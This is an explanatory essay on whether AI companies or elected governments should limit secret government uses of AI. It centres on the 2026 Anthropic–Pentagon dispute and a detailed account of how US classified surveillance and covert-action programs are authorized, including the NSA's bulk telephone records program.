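# Secret executive uses of AI and the limits of democratic authorization

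## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often attach conditions when they sell it to governments, and in 2026 a dispute over such conditions started a public argument in the United States about who is entitled to set them. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal court in California rejected that designation under one statute in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it under another in September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From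 DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). In November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic's critics say an unelected company should not overrule an elected government. One answer is that neither voters nor legislators ever approved many of the disputed uses of AI, because the government keeps them secret.

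### Developer restrictions and "any lawful use"

A *developer restriction* is a limit that an AI company sets, often in a contract, on how a customer may use its model. For example, Anthropic's general usage policies forbid customers from using Claude to design weapons or to track people's locations without their consent, as Breaking Defense noted in *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). The two exceptions the company defended in February were much narrower.

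Other restrictions are technical. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company provides its models only through the cloud, never on hardware in the field where they might steer a weapon. It also runs classifiers, programs that check whether anyone is breaking the agreed limits. A contract term helps only if somebody notices the breach, and a developer may never hear of a breach inside a classified network. A technical block takes effect at the moment of use, which makes it harder to evade but also gives the company more power over what the customer does.

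Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about how far the company's restrictions reach into military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no role in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, told Pirate Wires in *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash* (2026) that Anthropic had suggested he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called that account false.

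An *"any lawful use" clause*, also worded "all lawful uses", is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid. In a January 9 memo, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the phrase into every contract for AI services. He also told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the Pentagon reportedly did not want to buy models with built-in limits on otherwise legal uses.

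Under the clause, the law sets the limits instead of the vendor's list, and the law can change. OpenAI's contract refers to Defense Department policies as well as statutes, and a critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) found nothing in the published terms to stop officials from changing those policies later. OpenAI's head of national security said the company meant the law as it stood on the day of signing, but the blog post *All Lawful Use*, from Astral Codex Ten, argues that contracts do not usually work that way. The government may also stop negotiating the limits with each vendor. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes procurement rules, still in draft in spring 2026, that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use.

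### The objection from democracy

The *legitimacy objection* is the claim that a company lacks the democratic standing to limit what an elected government does with AI. Michael made this objection to reporters in February. He explained that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. A company that adds its own prohibitions, he said, would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed," which he called "not democratic." He said the country already has a robust set of surveillance laws that went through the democratic process. He also told Breaking Defense and the other reporters present that the Pentagon wanted guardrails, provided they suited military work.

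Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, has made the fullest case for letting elected leaders set the limits. He is not a neutral party, since he sells to the Pentagon. Exasperated Alien's *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting* attacks his argument but quotes one of his posts as probably the best version of it. In that post, he asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He favors elected leaders because people can vote the authorities who make these decisions in and out, and he holds this view whoever is in the White House. In remarks reported by Angelo (2026) in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he said that a defense company that goes beyond what legislators and elected leaders require is asking for a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy.

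Luckey also makes two practical arguments that are harder to dismiss than the slogan. The first is about vague words. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People Who Don't Think the Government*, he wrote that even a seemingly innocent term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, is a moral minefield because it turns cultural differences into "massive control." Somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, or when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and if the vendor decides, it is judging military operations even if it doesn't want to. His second argument is that the military buys from many companies, and if each sets its own limits, planners must check every operation against a "patchwork" of rules, as he called it in an interview published in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*.

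This argument doesn't depend on the government being wise. Even if Anthropic is right about surveillance and the Pentagon is wrong, voters can replace a president and Congress can repeal a bad law, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive or repeal its terms of service. A supplier with different politics could use the same freedom to forbid something that most Americans want done. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argues that if AI becomes as important as Amodei predicts, a company that keeps the final say over its military use is building a power base that could rival the armed forces. Thompson thinks Anthropic should leave that decision to Congress and the president.

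People with no sympathy for Hegseth's methods have reached a similar view. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but holds that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should set the limits. In *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, Uren (2026) sees a strong case for Congress making the rules instead of a cabinet secretary and a chief executive negotiating them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Axios in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that a democracy is in a bad position when either the Pentagon or a company writes the rules.

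This version of the objection counts against Hegseth as much as against Anthropic. It differs from Michael's in that he would let the president and the agencies act within existing law until Congress legislates, while Uren and Feldstein want Congress to legislate. Gruber, who also worries about corporate rule, remarked that Congress was the one party absent from the affair.

### The reply

Birchtree's blog post *What are you going to do, stop me?* objects that Thompson and Luckey invoke democratic accountability to defend a demand that has no basis in statute. According to the post, Congress has passed no laws on the military use of AI and has never defined a fully autonomous weapon. Axios says, more cautiously, that few laws limit what the government can do with AI.

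Secrecy makes the complaint stronger, because voters cannot approve or punish a program they have never heard of. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written from inside OpenAI, gives the example of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The public might never have learned of the agency's overreach if Edward Snowden, a contractor, had not leaked its files in 2013. The files exposed *bulk collection*, the gathering of records about large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

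The reply depends on the idea of *authorization*, which means approval of an activity by someone entitled to give it. Authorization is democratic when it traces back to voters or their representatives. With that in hand, the argument runs:

1. The legitimacy objection has force only if the use that a company restricts carries democratic authorization.
2. Many secret government uses of AI carry little or no democratic authorization.
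3. So a company that restricts them overrides a decision of the executive, not a decision of the people.

Premise 1 is false if the objection is about who has the right to decide, regardless of what has been decided so far. If a town council has never voted on closing a road, a resident who puts up a barrier has still made a decision that belonged to the council. Someone who thinks Congress should set the limits on AI can say the same of Anthropic, even where Congress has done nothing. Luckey's patchwork argument also applies without any authorization, because five sets of company rules are just as awkward for a program Congress never heard of as for one it debated.

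The premise that many secret uses lack authorization is a factual claim. It would be false if legislators had generally known what the secret programs did and approved them, for example by passing statutes whose reach they understood or by funding the programs after full briefings. Michael's remark about surveillance laws gives this possibility some support. So does a comment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who told Axios that the department already has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a vacuum, though the executive branch makes that policy itself.

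The words "little or no" in premise 2 also matter. Exasperated Alien argues that democratic legitimacy comes in degrees and depends on whether the government campaigned on the action, how many branches oversaw it, how much public and legislative debate it received, and whether it was legal. On that view, a secret program could have some legitimacy but much less than a law passed after open debate. Anyone testing the premise then has to say how much legitimacy is enough. They also have to rely largely on programs that have since come to light, because outsiders cannot count the ones that remain secret.

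The conclusion needs more than the two premises. It also depends on a distinction between the executive and the people, which a defender of the Pentagon can reject. Americans elect a president knowing that he will make decisions they will never see, so perhaps his secret decisions are also theirs, in the only sense possible in a large country. If so, the election itself provides the authorization that is missing according to premise 2.

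The conclusion also covers only secret, unauthorized uses, while companies restrict whole categories of use. A ban on fully autonomous weapons applies equally to a weapon that Congress debated and funded in open session. "Overrides" may also be too strong a word. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that the Department may choose other contractors. If the Department can buy an equally good model elsewhere, the restriction raises its costs but doesn't prevent it from doing anything. Even a reply that defeats the objection would not show that the company has any right to decide.

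### Lawful, authorized and right

Both sides tend to conflate whether a use of AI is lawful, whether voters or their representatives authorized it, and whether it is right, though these questions can have different answers.

*Commercially purchased data* shows how the first two can differ. These are personal records, such as phone locations, that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining by court order. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Michael replied in Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet at mass scale, and that mass surveillance is not the Department's business. Whichever of them is right,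 the lack of a law against the practice does not mean that anyone voted to allow it.

A use can also be lawful under rules that the executive wrote for itself. OpenAI's contract cites Executive Order 12333, a presidential directive on intelligence gathering. Mike Masnick of Techdirt calls it one of the largest loopholes through which intelligence agencies collect Americans' communications, and warns that the agencies give ordinary English words their own meanings. Michael's claim that surveillance law went through the democratic process describes statutes, but it doesn't automatically extend to an order that a president signed or to an agency's private interpretation of a statute or order.

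Conversely, Congress could approve a surveillance program by a large majority after months of televised debate, and a court could still find it unconstitutional. A program could also be democratically approved and constitutional but morally wrong. Exasperated Alien sees nothing improper in a company having stricter moral standards than Congress has enacted. That may well be true, but it addresses what is right and leaves open who gets to decide that for a government.

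Anthropic gives different reasons for its two exceptions. Its objection to mass domestic surveillance is partly about authorization, because legislators never considered what AI now lets the government do with the data it buys. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human, but that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defense. A vote in Congress could authorize the surveillance, but it would not address the concern about reliability.

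## How is a classified program authorized, and who is told?

A classified intelligence program in the United States usually has several layers of approval, which depend on what the program does. If the National Security Agency collects a foreign official's emails from an American internet company, it needs a court order. If the CIA secretly pays a newspaper in the official's country to change its editorial position, the president has to sign a document. If the NSA picks up the official's calls from an antenna overseas, it may need neither. Whether a secret use of AI has democratic authorization therefore depends partly on which approval process it went through.

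### Statutes, executive orders and legal opinions

Authorization normally starts with a public statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers wiretapping inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and the National Security Act of 1947 covers covert action and reports to Congress. Anyone can read these laws, but they permit types of activity and don't name programs. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This surveillance also captures Americans' messages. A voter who read Section 702 would have learned that such surveillance was legal, but not which foreigners the agencies watched or what they did with the results.

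Much intelligence work rests on an executive order, which is weaker authority than a statute. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, still sets the main rules for intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, most of it abroad. The order assigns each agency its tasks and forbids agencies to collect, keep or share information about Americans except under procedures that the agency's head issues and the attorney general approves. Most of these procedures are public, some with passages blacked out. Congress never voted on the order, and the president can change it alone.

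A president may not have to publish a change to an executive order. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate in 2007 that he had read classified Justice Department opinions on the question. According to those opinions, a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. If the department still holds that view, a voter who reads an order today can't be sure that it describes what the agencies are doing.

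Lawyers then have to decide that the statute or order covers the program. An agency's general counsel usually does this and may send hard questions to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. These lawyers can stop a program, so their review is a real check, but they work for the executive, and the president can replace their leaders. Their work can also produce a *secret interpretation*, a classified reading of a public law that the public could not infer from the law's text, as happened with Americans' telephone records. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that his organization has fought such interpretations for decades.

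Surveillance inside the United States may also need an order from the *FISA Court*, which reviews foreign intelligence surveillance mostly in secret and usually hears only from the government. Ordinarily, the government describes a target and shows probable cause that the target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. Section 702 worked differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected messages. The court then approved these procedures together for up to a year, without ruling on each target.

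The court can affect how the program is used. Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which favors the program, describes limits on using its data to vet travelers. These limits followed a warning from an *amicus*, an outside adviser to the court, that vetting could expose Americans' identities. But the court's orders are classified, and the government often publishes them only months later, with redactions. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden read into the Congressional Record on April 30, 2026, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the executive to release the court's March order on Section 702 within 15 days. By June 22, the order had apparently not been released, and the House had already voted on whether to extend the program.

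### Covert action and notice to Congress

A *covert action* is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The US Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine in a written *finding* that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that participates significantly, and it can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency, the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours.

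The definition leaves out activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so surveillance normally needs no finding. It also leaves out traditional military activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes concern in Congress that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment" and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees. The armed services and appropriations committees oversee military operations instead, but they don't typically get advance notice of the sensitive ones.

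The president must generally report a finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the covert action starts. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, he can tell only the *Gang of Eight*: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this option in 1980, after Jimmy Carter didn't tell the committees about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until it had failed. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested briefing a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

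The remaining committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must let them read the finding or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing to withhold it. He can repeat this every 180 days, and the statute sets no end date. He can also withhold advance notice from everyone in Congress, as long as he informs the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. No member of Congress can veto the action, and Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law to make that clear.

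For intelligence work other than covert action, agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed," but each agency determines which of its activities it must report. Official examples of reportable activities include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. An agency that ran a new AI model over data it already held would have to judge whether that was reportable. An agency generally has 14 days to notify the committees after it decides that an activity is reportable.

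The executive has sometimes briefed only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, known as the "Gang of Four," on its most sensitive collection programs. No statute provides for this practice. The Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance program this way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

### Money and the classified annex

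Congress's strongest power is over money, and it decides most intelligence spending in secret. The annual intelligence authorization act comes with a *classified annex*, which sets out the sums for particular programs. The intelligence committees write the annex, and the appropriations committees handle the corresponding spending. Other members can generally arrange to read it in a secure room, but they can't debate its contents in open session. Voters see the public text of the act and, after the year ends, the total intelligence budget.

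Agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. For other activities they generally need specific authorization, though they can move money to a more urgent activity if they notify the committees. The CIA can also start a covert action without asking Congress for more money, by drawing on a contingency reserve that Congress fills each year. The Congressional Research Service suggests that leaders who objected to an action could persuade the committees not to refill the reserve. They would first have to tell the committees about the action.

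| Step | Who learns of the program | Who can refuse | What a voter can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statute | Possibly nobody, since the law permits a type of activity | Either chamber; the president, by veto | The text, the public debate and the votes |
| Executive Order 12333 and attorney general procedures | Officials who run the program and apply the rules | The president, the attorney general or the agency's head | The order and most of the procedures |
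| Legal opinion | Agency lawyers and sometimes the Justice Department | The lawyers, though the president can replace their leaders | Usually nothing |
| FISA Court order, where the law requires one | The judges, the government's lawyers and companies that must help | The court; a company can challenge its instructions there | A redacted opinion, often months later |
| Presidential finding, for covert action | The president, close advisers and the agencies involved | The president | Nothing, unless someone leaks or declassifies it |
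| Notice to Congress | Two committees, or eight leaders, or sometimes four | Nobody, though members can object and oppose funding | Usually nothing |
| Classified annex | The committees, and other members who go to read it | Congress, by denying money; the president, by veto | The act's public text and a yearly total |

### What a briefed member can do

In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the warrantless surveillance program and then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not consult staff or counsel on his own, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (Media Matters, 2006). He kept a copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the press had exposed the program.

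Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their staff do, and the executive can restrict a briefing to exclude even cleared aides. Members depend on aides for detail, and a surveillance program raises hard questions of law and engineering. Without aides, the only experts in the room may work for the agency that runs the program. Critics of Gang of Eight briefings add that members can't take notes or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. A member also can't ask constituents about a secret program without revealing it. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so a senator could disclose a secret there, but the Senate could punish him for it.

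The executive also decides what to classify, mostly under presidential orders. Guariglia wants Congress to set the rules for classified information by statute, because an administration can otherwise withhold what legislators need to find gaps in the law.

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He didn't remember Rockefeller objecting at the many briefings they had attended together. A briefed senator can indeed complain to the president, raise the matter with other briefed members and try to cut off the money. But cutting off money takes votes, and Rockefeller couldn't tell most of his colleagues what he wanted them to vote against. So although the executive informed somebody in Congress, his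 briefing is poor evidence that Congress agreed.

### The checks that come afterwards

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside the agencies. They can examine classified files and report to both the agency's head and Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing one. A federal judge found that September that Trump had broken this law, but she did not reinstate them. The offices still exist, but an inspector general who is preparing a damaging report now has reason to doubt that the law will protect their job.

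The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programs, is in worse condition. The administration dismissed all three of its Democratic members in January 2025, according to The Record's *Democrat members of US surveillance watchdog fired after refusing to resign*. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it can't begin new investigations or issue board reports, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out, though its staff can continue work the board already approved.

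The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did publish a *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) in April 2026, which lists Williams as the only member. Reason reports that it found FBI searches for Americans' information fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5% compliance with the latest rules. Wyden told people not to fall for it. The board's spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules adopted in October 2024 by a board with a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The figures may well be accurate, but the board is meant to be bipartisan and had no Democratic member left to dissent.

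Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025, but the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause. The Court later left in place a ruling that denied the same protection to members of the National Labor Relations Board, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*.

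LeBlanc and Felten were still contesting their firing in November 2026. Their lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the privacy board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). They might also argue that the board differs from the trade commission because the board mostly investigates and advises, but *Slaughter* still makes their case harder.

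Declassified FISA Court opinions depend less on who sits on a board. They have helped expose abuses, including the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data for information about people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 6 Capitol riot. But the public learned of those searches long after the FBI made them, and the executive branch carries out the declassification.

### The case for calling this democratic control

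Elected officials built most of this system. Congress passed FISA after investigations in the 1970s exposed spying on Americans. It revised the rules on findings in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to end the president's power to limit briefings to eight leaders. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress kept that power but added the 180-day rule. Perhaps that was a bad compromise, but elected officials made it through public legislation. Most voters presumably want their country to have spies and understand that spies can't publish their plans. On this view, voters elect people to oversee secret programs for them.

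Congress also responds when it dislikes how the courts read its laws. After the FISA Court held that some communications companies fell outside Section 702, Congress widened the definition of covered companies in 2024. Opponents warned publicly that the new wording could reach small businesses.

Most importantly, Congress can end a program. In June 2026 the House rejected a temporary extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Democrats refused to support an extension while Trump kept Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as his choice for acting director of national intelligence. Trump nominated someone else, but the law still expired on June 12. Congress let it expire even though officials credit Section 702 with supplying material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence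 briefing, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

The surveillance has continued under existing court orders, which allow it until March 17, 2027. Companies that refuse to help risk fines of $250,000 a day. The top Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress takes over, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

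Six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary," to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap. The rest of FISA would still restrict what such an order could permit inside the United States. Within those limits, the president would be replacing a power that Congress had let expire with one it had never voted on.

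Section 702 is also an unusually favorable example for defenders of the system, because it was a public statute with an expiry date. Its supporters needed a majority to renew it, which gave its opponents leverage. Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date, and a covert action can begin without a vote in Congress. Members who want to stop either kind of activity have to assemble a majority themselves, for a new law that the president may veto or for a cut in the classified annex. Many of the colleagues whose votes they need may not know that the activity exists.

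## Who authorized the bulk collection programs revealed in 2013?

The National Security Agency collected Americans' telephone records in bulk from October 2001 until November 2015. Few secret programs are as well documented, because Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013 led the government to declassify court orders and briefing papers, which judges and an oversight board then examined. The president authorized the program through secret orders until May 2006, when the FISA Court began authorizing it, also through secret orders. Congress openly approved it only in June 2015, in the law that ended it after a final six months.

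The agency was collecting *metadata*, which is data about a communication other than its content. The records showed the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call. They did not include names, but anyone can usually find out who a number belongs to.

### From the president's order to the court's

President George W. Bush signed the first order in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), it was highly classified and authorized surveillance inside the United States without court orders, based on Bush's finding that the attacks had created an extraordinary emergency. It let the NSA intercept the contents of certain international communications and collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Bush renewed it every month or two until 2007, each time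 finding that the emergency continued. In 2009 the inspectors general of several agencies wrote that it had gradually become "a permanent surveillance tool."

Officials briefed key members of Congress and the presiding judge of the FISA Court, but nobody outside the executive branch had to agree. Senator Rockefeller told Cheney that he could not evaluate this surveillance.

In 2003 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel began to review the program's legal basis and concluded that the office could not support all of the program. After a long internal argument, Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata in March 2004. Four months later the government persuaded Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the FISA Court to allow that collection under a part of FISA written for devices that record the numbers a phone dials. Her opinion became the model for the telephone program.

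The bulk collection of telephone records continued under the president's authority until 2006. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting calls and emails without warrants. The telephone companies, which were also handing over metadata, grew uneasy, so the government decided to get a court order that would compel them to provide it.

The government chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. An earlier version, from 1998, let the FBI obtain records from only four types of business, such as car rental firms, and only with specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone and dropped the need for specific facts. It became one of the most disputed parts of the Patriot Act. Congress renewed it in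 March 2006 after months of debate and added a safeguard requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation.

While Congress publicly debated these limits, executive branch lawyers were planning to use the section to collect nearly everyone's call records, which the debate did not address. The government's legal memorandum to the FISA Court is dated May 23, 2006, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. The ten-page order mostly set rules for handling the records, and he wrote no opinion explaining why the statute allowed the collection. The NSA kept receiving the same records without a break.

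### Why everyone's calls counted as "relevant"

The government argued to the court that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, and that analysts could find them only by searching a complete archive. It concluded that every record in the archive was relevant to the FBI's terrorism investigations, though it conceded that a substantial portion would have nothing to do with terrorists.

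The oversight board's majority called this reasoning circular. If the government builds a tool that works by searching everything, then everything becomes relevant, and the word "relevant" no longer limits what the government can collect. The same argument would justify collecting everyone's bank card, hotel and library records, since terrorists use those services too.

The government's best answer was that courts already read "relevant" generously. A grand jury, which investigates crimes before trial, can demand large sets of records knowing that most will be useless. In 1987, an appeals court upheld a demand for records of all the money orders above $1,000 that Western Union's main agent in Kansas City had handled in more than two years. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, Judge Gerard Lynch (2015) accepted that such demands can be very broad but pointed out that each had limits,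 such as a period of time or the facts of a particular fraud. The telephone orders, by contrast, covered all calls indefinitely into the future, and the government never named the particular investigation they were relevant to.

The 2006 application also left out several legal difficulties. Under Section 215, the FBI receives the records, but these went to the NSA. The section covers things that can be produced, but these orders required companies to hand over, every day, records that had not existed when the judge signed. Another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, forbids telephone companies from giving the government customer records except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise that conflict with the court until late 2008, and the court ruled in the government's favor. No opposing lawyer took part in 2006 to raise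 any of these points.

Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full opinion on the statutory basis on August 29, 2013, more than seven years after the first order and twelve weeks after the leak. Until then, even a member of Congress with access to every document from the court would have found orders declaring the records relevant, but no judge's explanation of why they were relevant.

### How far a query reached

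The court's rules restricted what analysts could do with the archive. An analyst started from a *seed*, usually a telephone number. Before the analyst could search, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's order. In the first *hop*, the software returned every number that had been in contact with the seed. The second hop added every number in contact with those, and the third added the contacts of the numbers from the second.

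The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrated the effect by supposing that each number has 75 new contacts. The first hop then reaches 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625 more, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 more. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, so multiplying these figures by 300 gives a rough total for a year.

| Hop | New numbers per seed | Running total per seed | Running total for 300 seeds |
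|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Second | 5,625 | 5,700 | 1,710,000 |
| Third | 421,875 | 427,575 | 128,272,500 |

This is an illustration, and real totals may have been much lower, because people's contacts overlap, the networks around different seeds overlap, and NSA technicians could remove numbers with an unusually high volume of calls. But it shows why 300 searches a year was a poor measure of the program's reach. From late 2012 the court also let the NSA run these queries automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store." Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they had no suspicion about the number they entered.

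Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of two board members who dissented from parts of the report, thought such arithmetic failed to distinguish collecting records from looking at them. She wrote that people saw less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. Her figure is compatible with the table, which counts the numbers analysts could look up, not the ones they actually looked up.

The NSA did not follow the court's rules. Since the court's supervision began, the agency had used an automated "alert list" to check incoming records every day against thousands of phone numbers. By January 2009, officials had approved fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 18,000 numbers on the list. The agency had built the system under the president's program, before the court's rules existed. It told the court it had understood the rules to cover only "archived" data, an explanation that Judge Reggie Walton said "strains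 credulity." The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, admitted that no single person had fully understood the system.

For more than two years, the court had been authorizing a program that differed from the one the NSA was running. Walton made the agency seek the court's approval for each number it searched, a restriction that lasted about six months. He let the collection continue because the government repeatedly told him it was vital to national security. Rachel Brand, the other dissenting board member, saw the episode as evidence that oversight worked, since the government reported its own violations and the court corrected them long before any leak. That is fair, but the court could catch the problem only once the Justice Department understood it, and Walton wrote that he had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the program.

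### What Congress knew when it renewed the law

Section 215 had an expiry date, and Congress extended it in February 2010 and again in May 2011. Defenders of the program treated these votes as *ratification*, meaning that Congress had approved the program after it began by renewing the law it rested on.

They had some evidence. The executive had briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers and given them the first court order and the application for it. In December 2009 it also sent the intelligence committees a five-page classified paper and encouraged them to show it to every member of Congress, which they did. A member who read the 2011 version would have learned the most important fact about the program, that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies," including calls within the United States.

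The paper was much less helpful on whether the program was legal, and contained no legal analysis. It mentioned that analysts needed reasonable suspicion about a seed, but not that one query could give them access to the full calling records of thousands of other people. It acknowledged compliance problems without conveying how serious Walton had found them. Members had to read it in a secure room within a limited period, and could not take their notes away or discuss it with their personal staff.

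In February 2011 the executive supplied the updated paper. The Senate intelligence committee shared it with all senators, but the House intelligence committee did not share it with the rest of the House. A representative who took office in January 2011 and sat on neither the intelligence nor the judiciary committee therefore voted on the extension without being offered either version. The extension passed the House by 250 votes to 153 and the Senate by 72 to 23. During the debate Senator Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was.

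Donesa (2014), in *Is Secret Law Really Either?*, argues that parts of all three branches knew about the surveillance and ratified it within their own powers. Judge Mary McLaughlin of the FISA Court also counted the renewals in the program's favor, in an October 2013 opinion reproduced in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018). Cook considered the briefings a sensible substitute for public debate about secrets. In 2011, the executive sent the paper but a committee of elected legislators kept it from the rest of the House, which doesn't fit neatly with the view that the executive was deceitful.

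But this evidence shows more about the committees than about Congress as a whole. Committee members knew about the program and probably had enough information to object. In 2011, the rest of the House had much less information, and voters had none.

Voters came close to getting an answer at a public hearing on March 12, 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and added that it did not do so "wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before. After the leak, Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later apologized to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had not been thinking of Section 215.

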